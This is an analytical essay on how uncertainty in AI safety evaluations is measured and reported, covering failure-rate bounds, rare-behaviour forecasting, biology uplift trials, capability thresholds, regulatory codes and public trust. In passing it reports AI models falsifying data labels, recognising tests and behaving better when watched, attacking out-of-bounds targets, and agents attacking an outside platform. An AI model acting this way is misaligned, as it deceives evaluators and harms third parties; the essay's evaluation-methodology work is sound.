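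Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators studying whether people could lose control of AI systems should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then form their own views without trusting the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets will prevent full transparency. When evidence is withheld, a stated margin of error matters even more, because readers can't calculate their own.

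### No failures in 300 trials

The difference between an estimate and a cautious summary is clearest when a test finds no failures. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials, the unbiased estimate of its failure rate is zero. But a model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would have a 74% chance of passing all 300.

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

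(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%. With a uniform prior, the 95th percentile of the plausible failure rates is almost equal to this bound, so 3/n is also the best single number for someone with r = 19. For r = 9, the best number is about 2.3/n.

A bound of 1% is weak for a widely used model, because it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million requests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

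OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two much larger tests with no failures. OpenAI simulated the model's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one flag in 18,000 tasks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model would falsify data labels in a simulated research project. It found no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, so the upper bound is about one in 6,700 runs.

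Both bounds apply only to trials like the ones in the test. When Apollo left the explanation of the harm out of the prompt, the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about one in 590, a rate far above the bound.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 variants of each of 10 prompts. If the variants of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. If the correlation between variants of the same prompt is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 and the bound is roughly 14%. The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a test without failures, because all the results are the same, so they have to take it from other tests or models.

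Independence also fails when a developer finds a problem, retrains the model and runs the same prompts again. A clean second run may only mean that retraining fixed the model's responses to those prompts. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are not random draws from the population the evaluator sampled. If the grader misses some failures, the bound applies only to those it can detect.

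### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Pass/fail results don't show how close a model came to failing. Two models may both refuse all 300 harmful requests in a test, even if one had a 1% chance of complying with the most effective request and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and use this to predict failures in much larger deployments.

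They first convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the most dangerous prompts, they assume a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits the line ln(share) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, where the share is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests such a line for many distributions. The most dangerous of n prompts should score near the level that only 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which is then converted back to a probability.

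For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 1%. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behaviour about 5% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

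Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which was the chance that it would make the model produce one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, averaging below 2 percentage points. In a smaller test with sampled answers, which is closer to real use, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

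The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues call this a bias, because they define an unbiased method as one that is too low half the time, but they also point out that underestimates give developers a false sense of security. By the quantile rule, forecasts that are too low 34% of the time suit someone with an r of about 2. A developer with r = 9 would want forecasts that are too low only 10% of the time. Choosing such a forecast requires a distribution of plausible values, which the method doesn't yet provide.

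A deployment can also be risky even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average when they used 1,000 prompts.

The deployments tested were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while real models receive billions of requests. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same source. The method can therefore account for the difference in scale, but a new kind of attack could make its forecasts much too low.

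### What an inconclusive trial excludes

Some safety studies neither show a clear danger nor establish that the risk is low. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either leading language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a person completed a sequence of three laboratory tasks that simulates part of a process with potentially dangerous uses. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

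The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. A headline saying that the models made no significant difference would be accurate but easy to misread as evidence that they had no effect.

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of novices would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. The trial's interval for the ratio still includes that value. The results do exclude a success rate near 40% with language models, since the 95% Wilson interval for that group runs from 2% to 13%. So few novices completed the sequence under these conditions that the trial provided little information about the ratio. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36%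 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, using the partial pooling described earlier. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. (This interval has the same upper end as the earlier one by coincidence.) For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the study tracked, people with language models were also more likely to reach the step. Both findings suggest some benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, and steps in the same task are not independent evidence.

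The same trial could therefore yield a headline ratio of 0.79 or 1.4. For a reader with r = 9, the best single number for a typical task would be about 2.1, the 90th percentile if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A fivefold increase in success on a typical task looks very unlikely. But the chance that language models increase success by at least half is about 40%, so a reader worried about an effect of that size has learned little from the trial.

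*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found a much clearer effect than the laboratory trial did. Access to language models multiplied the novices' odds of success by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial reports its effect in terms of success rates, and on that measure the increase here is about 3.4-fold. The two studies don't contradict each other, because answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it.

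Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against inferring one such skill from another too quickly. In her example, a model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed.

### Errors with a suspected direction

Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The language models were from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Newer models and more skilled users would probably have done better, although participants who used the models more did not succeed more often on the one task where Hong and colleagues tested this.

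Weak elicitation biases automated tests in a clearer direction, towards underestimating the model. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may be due to poor prompts or tools. In the earlier example, with 12 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%. If the elicitation was weak, 18% is still a valid lower limit, but 45% is not an upper limit on what a better-equipped attacker could achieve. As with a leaked test, more attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

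Under-elicited tests can therefore provide good evidence that a danger exists, but weak evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges that its capability evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model could do.

Refusals are one source of under-elicitation. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may reflect this training rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI publishes both the raw score and a cautious score that counts refusals as successes. The table gives both scores for the four tests that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals that treat each question as one trial.

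| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusals counted as successes | Interval for the adjusted score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 56% | 63% | 58–68% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41% | 45% | 36–55% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63% | 90% | 80–95% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48% | 63% | 56–71% | 36% |

The adjustment moves the tacit-knowledge test score from well below the threshold to above it. It also overcorrects, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much the result depends on the adjustment.

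A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those of contaminated tests. In Apollo's evaluation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

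The possible error from a model recognising tests is much larger than the sampling noise. In the simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.06%, with a sampling interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. But its reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the runs. If Astra would misbehave in all of those cases in real use, the true rate would be nearly 10%. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but it shows that the true rate could lie well outside the sampling interval.

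The comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more reliable. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags, and 57% fewer when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Test recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges and watched for attacks on outside software projects. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test result overstates the danger. AISI had not yet established whether this was the case. An evaluator who automatically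 adds a cautious margin for test recognition could therefore make such an estimate less accurate. It is better to state the probable direction of the error, give the reasons, and show how the result changes under different assumptions.

### How developers word threshold findings

Developers often summarise their safety tests by stating whether a model has reached a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" means that the upper bound of the plausible values is above the threshold. But OpenAI attributed the finding to internal evaluations and expert assessments and did not state a bound or a probability, so the phrase could describe a 5% chance or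 a 60% chance.

By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra "meets" the threshold. The evidence included expert-supervised tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A finding like this doesn't need an interval, and neither did the first completion of AISI's "Cooling Tower" attack. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but that doesn't invalidate OpenAI's successes. However, one version of the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and it takes judgement to conclude from two systems that Astra can attack many.

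Negative findings need stronger statistical support, since they are claims about what a model cannot do. OpenAI concluded that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four relevant tests, including 0.53 and 0.40 on two tests with thresholds of 0.60. This conclusion depends on comparing point scores with thresholds that OpenAI set with the help of expert opinion, several of which it describes as preliminary and difficult to set. If a score is only a lower bound on a capability, it can't show that the capability is below the threshold. OpenAI partly addresses this by also testing a version of the model that it trained not to refuse.

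As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached the lower "High" threshold in biology, because the model passed three of the four tests in the table. This is reasonable if missing a danger would do serious harm. Even the fourth test doesn't show that Astra is below the threshold, because the interval for its adjusted score includes 54%.

Anthropic has worded some of its findings as comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Comparisons help because errors from weak elicitation or a flawed test may affect both models about equally and partly cancel out. But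 the conclusion can be no sounder than the earlier assessment of the reference model. "Not more capable" is also a negative finding, so it should be reported with an upper bound on how much more capable the new model could be.

Some thresholds have no numerical scale, so no test score directly shows whether a model has crossed them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is now the ability to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below this threshold but deployed the corresponding protections anyway. It argues that defining thresholds by such an extreme capability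 makes developers more likely to conclude "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would reduce this effect.

Deploying protections below the threshold is consistent with a high cost ratio, although Anthropic didn't express its finding that way. Experts who can't give a confidence interval can still give a probability. If they put the chance that a model is over the threshold at 15%, a reader with r = 9 would want the stronger safeguards and a reader with r = 3 would not. "Not crossed" would fairly summarise the experts' best guess, but neither reader could decide from that summary alone whether the stronger safeguards were needed.

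## What regulators ask for and what reports contain

A regulator who receives a finding such as "not crossed" can ask for the results behind it. The rules a developer follows determine what it must then supply, and most current rules on AI evaluation are voluntary, unfinished or both.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for meeting those duties, as its drafters explain in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's part on severe risks. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may also show compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

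The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets "high scientific and technical rigour" as its standard for evaluations, and its glossary divides this into three parts. Internal validity means results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings. External validity means results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

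For internal validity, the glossary lists large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, keeping test data out of training, and rerunning evaluations under different conditions. These are examples, introduced with "may be shown by, e.g." rather than "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. The list doesn't commit a provider to a particular sample size or mention confidence intervals.

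Of the listed items, power (the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size) would help a regulator most. Suppose a developer gives an old and a new model 100 attempts each at some dangerous tasks, and the true success rate has risen from 30% to 40%. A significance test has about a 32% chance of detecting the increase. In the other two thirds of cases, the developer could truthfully report no significant change. If the report also stated the power, the regulator could see that this result is weak evidence against an increase. Raising the power to 80% would take about 355 attempts per model.

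Rerunning a test under different conditions is also useful because it can show the effects of the prompt and the harness, which ordinary intervals leave out.

The definition of internal validity doesn't settle whether a provider should report a raw score or a shrunken one. If "accurate" means having a small typical error, the shrunken score is often better, but if a deliberately biased method counts as a shortcoming, only the raw score qualifies. A provider can avoid the problem by sending both scores, along with the prior, to the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the reports.

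The Code's rule on elicitation is in some tension with accuracy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises this rule as requiring state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of potential misusers. An evaluator who tries many prompts and tools and reports the best result complies with the rule, but that result will probably be too high unless the evaluator scores the best set-up on new tasks.

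The Code also requires independent external evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code states that they should get access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Refusals would distort that version's results less.

However, a provider doesn't need external evaluators if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a "similarly safe or safer" model. Both exemptions can therefore depend on showing that a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. This is a negative finding that needs strong statistical support, but outsiders may be unable to check it when the provider relies on it for an exemption.

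The wording on forecasts is firmer. Providers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties. A similar requirement could easily be written for evaluation results.

Even with better reports, the AI Office would need staff to read them. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties and recommended a safety unit of 100 staff. They also warned that the Act's training compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A small office could recompute results for that many models only if the reports used a consistent format.

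### Guidance for evaluators

In the United States, the closest equivalent is a draft of voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of a document called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. One of its three parts is on analysing and reporting results. NIST describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", and it asked commenters which of the practices in the draft were already established. (A separate NIST publication, by Keller and colleagues, covers the statistical models described earlier.)

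The draft focuses on what models can do. In its comments, Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. A buyer would want to know, for example, whether a model that scores 70% always passes the same tasks, because users could then learn which tasks to give it. A report can show this only if it includes results from several attempts at each task.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which advises third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. NIST (2026) had already noted that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts. The agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence of an independent consensus than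 it appears.

Results would be easier to judge if evaluators followed the network's advice. The network recommends calculating a benchmark's statistical power to check whether it has enough items, and comparing an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. If evaluators also published the grader's error rates, readers could correct the score themselves. The network also advises evaluators who refine a prompt or a scoring rule to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see how many variants the evaluator tried, which they need to know to judge how much of the best score is due to luck.

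But the guidance ends with running and debugging the evaluation, and explicitly leaves out how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether to report a raw score, an interval or an upper bound. The guidance also excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of a model's tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps people. Most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities and behaviour comes from these kinds of evaluation. The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to other sources for the rest, such as RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) for studies of human users.

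Omitting agents will matter more as developers deploy more of them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel explains that expanding an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. NPR also reports that the heads of six AI companies signed a document in September 2026 pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators still have no uniform set of rules to follow.

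PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against overinterpreting the early results of its programme of tests on unseen data because the programme started with few datasets and tasks. An interval calculated within one dataset would not include the uncertainty from having so few datasets and tasks, so NIST was right to state it in words.

### What published results leave out

Audits of published evaluations suggest that most fall well short of this guidance. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic studies of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave only point estimates, four gave some measure of variability for every result, and three did so for only some results. The review covers one field and a small sample. If the 28 sets were a random draw from a larger literature, the 95%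 interval for the share giving only point estimates would be 57% to 87%.

Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed one study to show what fuller reporting would look like. In that study, a language model ranked equally qualified résumés with different names on them. The ratio was the selection rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured one. A ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination by a common rule of thumb. The average ratio for white and Black men was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768.

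This interval is very narrow, but the ratio in individual cases ranged from 0.042 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of cases (interval 54% to 57%) and below 0.666, another common threshold, in 21% (interval 20% to 22%). Changing the threshold moved the result by 35 points, while sampling error was little more than one point either way.

The reanalysis suggests combining the two results and reporting a chance of harm between about 20% and 57%. That range could mislead a regulator who has to apply the 0.8 rule, because each threshold defines a different quantity to estimate. This regulator should use the 55%, with its own interval. The combined range is appropriate for someone who doesn't know which threshold is right. Both intervals may also be too narrow for hiring in general, since the job descriptions came from only nine occupations.

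In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) did a much larger audit of whether published results contain enough information for someone to repeat the test. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of these combinations. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits of the evaluation were always missing.

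For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and third parties had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained an average of 16.6% of them. Comparing the same pairs is fairer than comparing all reports, because developers and third parties tend to choose different tests. Some of the missing details may be in technical reports that the database didn't capture, since many of its entries come from leaderboards. A regulator who relied on the public record would have the same difficulty finding them.

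The 96.5% figure is about repeating a test, not about how often reports state their uncertainty. A report could give every setting but no interval, or give a good interval but omit the temperature. The first would be more useful to someone who wants to check the result, and the second to someone who trusts the evaluator.

Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling noise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each task, and two organisations each run it once on the same 100 tasks. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time, even with identical set-ups. With 1,000 tasks, this would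 happen less than 2% of the time. So a 6-point gap may be due to chance on a small benchmark, but probably reflects a difference in set-up on a large one. The audit would be more informative if it compared each gap with its standard error.

Labels can also mislead. One of the audit's examples is a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The score comes from MATH-500, a smaller set, in a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. If the model attempted each of the 500 problems once, it missed three, and the 95% Wilson interval is 98.2% to 99.8%. Readers need to know that the test was MATH-500 to calculate this interval.

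The number of attempts also affects what a score means. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported about elicitation with the EU Code's requirement. Its examples include pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator who compared one developer's pass@5 score with another's single-attempt score could see a large difference between two identical models.

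Some reports do better, including those from OpenAI, AISI and METR described earlier, which give intervals or the number of questions or attempts. It is hard to excuse other reports for leaving these out, since including them is not difficult.

Reuel and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier reporting schemes, including STREAM, which they classify as covering only part of what an evaluation report should contain. They note that most such proposals have not been put into practice, partly because evaluators have to fill in another form by hand. Their own system instead extracts information from existing records, which reveals gaps with little extra work for the evaluator but can't recover settings that nobody recorded.

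### What a regulator needs to recompute a result

A regulator doesn't always need the test itself. How much they can calculate depends on how detailed the results are.

| Published information | What a regulator can calculate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | Nothing about the noise | Whether a lead could be chance |
| Score and number of tasks | A rough interval for independent tasks | Effects of related tasks and repeated runs |
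| Score, standard error and method | A combined estimate from several independent tests | Whether two models passed the same tasks |
| Passes and attempts for each task, with groups of related tasks marked | Clustered intervals, paired comparisons and pass@k | Whether the grader was right |
| Tasks and transcripts as well | Effects of grading errors and different scoring rules | How far the results apply to other kinds of task |

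The difference between the second row and the fourth can be large. Suppose a developer reports 70% on 300 programming tasks. The usual formula gives a margin of ±5.2 points. If the tasks come from 30 software projects, with ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a project, the correct margin is ±10 points. A regulator can't calculate this from the score and the number of tasks alone. Paired comparisons between models also require the results on individual tasks.

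To combine results from several independent tests of the same quantity, a regulator can weight each by the inverse of its squared standard error:

combined estimate = Σ(xᵢ/SEᵢ²) / Σ(1/SEᵢ²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/SEᵢ²).

If a developer reports 70% with a standard error of 5 points, and an outside evaluator reports 60% with a standard error of 3, a regulator can combine them into an estimate of 62.6% with a standard error of 2.6. Without the standard errors, the regulator could only take the plain average, 65%, and would not know how uncertain it was. The 10-point gap is 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

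The formula fails if the two tests share tasks, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the true combined standard error would be 3.1 points. The formula also fails if one of the numbers is a shrunken estimate or a cautious upper bound, since it would treat the evaluator's prior or safety margin as data. And if the two parties used different tools, the weighted average may not describe the model's performance with either set of tools.

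A regulator could do most of these calculations with a simple table with one row per attempt. Each row would give a task number, a group number for related tasks, and whether the attempt passed. It would also show whether the model refused or cheated, and whether the evaluator excluded the attempt. With the cheating column and the human task times, a regulator could calculate all three of METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and choose the treatment of cheating that fits the decision.

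Outsiders have already made good use of such data, for example in the reanalyses of METR's time horizons and in Wang's measurements of paired noise.

### Reasons for withholding task results

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. Questions about making a weapon, and especially a model's correct answers to them, could help someone make one. Publishing questions also risks contamination, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private.

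Both objections apply mainly to the content of the tasks. A row that records three passes in five attempts at task 17 contains no information about how to make a weapon, and training on it would not help a model answer the question. A developer can therefore publish task-level results under neutral labels and keep the questions and transcripts private. These results are enough to check the statistics, though they won't satisfy a regulator who doubts the grading.

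Even pass/fail results can leak answers if the developer of the tested model sees them for each question. Suppose a private test has multiple-choice questions with four options, and the developer has logged the questions its model received. The developer could submit a system that answers A to every question, then one that answers B, then one that answers C. After these three submissions, it would know the whole answer key. With only the overall score, it would need far more submissions. An evaluator with a private test should limit repeat submissions, or give the question-level results to a regulator and only the total to the developer.

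The EU's Code allows for this kind of confidential disclosure. A provider can show reproducibility by securely releasing "adequate amounts" of evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of what the office receives, including commercial secrets. But the Code doesn't define "adequate" in its glossary, and secure release is one of several options. A provider may instead point to a successful peer review or a third party's reproduction. Neither is a substitute for the data if a regulator wants to combine results across companies.

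Releasing pass/fail results takes little extra work, because the evaluator has to record them anyway to calculate the score. Transcripts can take much more, because a long agent run can produce a great deal of text and somebody may have to remove dangerous or private material. A reasonable compromise is to release all the pass/fail results and a random sample of transcripts. The sample has to be random because a developer who picks the transcripts could pick the ones where the grader was right.

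The sample can be small and still be useful. If a regulator checks 100 random transcripts and finds no grading errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. An error rate of 3% would hardly matter for a model that scored 50%, but it could matter a great deal if the claim is that the model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs. In that case, the regulator should ask for more transcripts of the kind where mistakes would change the result.

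### Access and evidence

Much of the debate in September 2026 was about a different remedy: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model just before release comes too late. Its main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to do this work itself, but its argument is sound.

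Employee-like access mainly helps with systematic error. An embedded evaluator can see whether the company tested the strongest version of its model, how many variants it tried and which results it left out. But access alone does not reduce noise or make the findings checkable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results.

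Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the outcome. This design is promising because a specific claim forces the developer and evaluators to define a target quantity before they see the results.

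Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches at least 95% of serious misbehaviour by its internal agents. An embedded evaluator plants 20 realistic cases, and the system catches all of them. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share it misses is 14%, so the test doesn't confirm the claim, regardless of how much access the evaluator had. With 59 planted cases and no misses, the bound would be just below 5%.

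Under that stricter test, a system that really catches 97% of cases would get through all 59 without a miss only about 17% of the time, so the evaluator would usually fail to confirm a true claim. Allowing a few misses in a suitably larger test would improve the odds, but an 80% chance of confirming the claim for this system would take roughly 600 cases. Planting 600 different and realistic cases is expensive, and variants of the same few cases would count for much less. The developer and the evaluator might reasonably settle for a weaker claim that they can afford to test.

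GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Frequent reports would catch problems sooner but create more chances for a false alarm. If four independent tests a year each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, 19% of years will have at least one. Publishing the counts each quarter would let readers pool the results when the system hasn't changed much. If the evaluators published only "no concerns found", readers could not tell whether four such reports were based on a total of 80 planted cases or 2,400.

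## How uncertainty is communicated to the public

Newspaper readers, unlike regulators, cannot ask a developer for the counts behind a score. They see only what the developer published and the journalist repeated, which is often a single number. Communicators sometimes leave out the uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly with official statistics. There seems to be no published experiment on how readers interpret stated uncertainty in AI evaluation results, so any lesson for AI has to be inferred from research on other subjects.

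### Does a stated range cost trust?

The best-known tests are four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

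Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random reader of the range would trust the number less than a random reader who saw the number alone about 54% of the time. For the verbal statement, this would be 65%. No effect would give 50%. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the verbal statement lowered it a little.

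Adding only the word "estimated" neither reduced trust nor made readers see the number as uncertain. In one experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust and "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not, although both give the same range. A later experiment found no significant loss of trust with either format, so the earlier result is only weak evidence for writing out the range.

The team also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and one version added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it no less. Participants already had a high opinion of the statisticians, so more suspicious readers might have reacted differently. The range includes 3.8%, so the reported rise could have been noise. The survey didn't ask readers whether they thought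 unemployment had really risen, and whether a difference is real is the kind of question that matters most for an AI leaderboard.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source.

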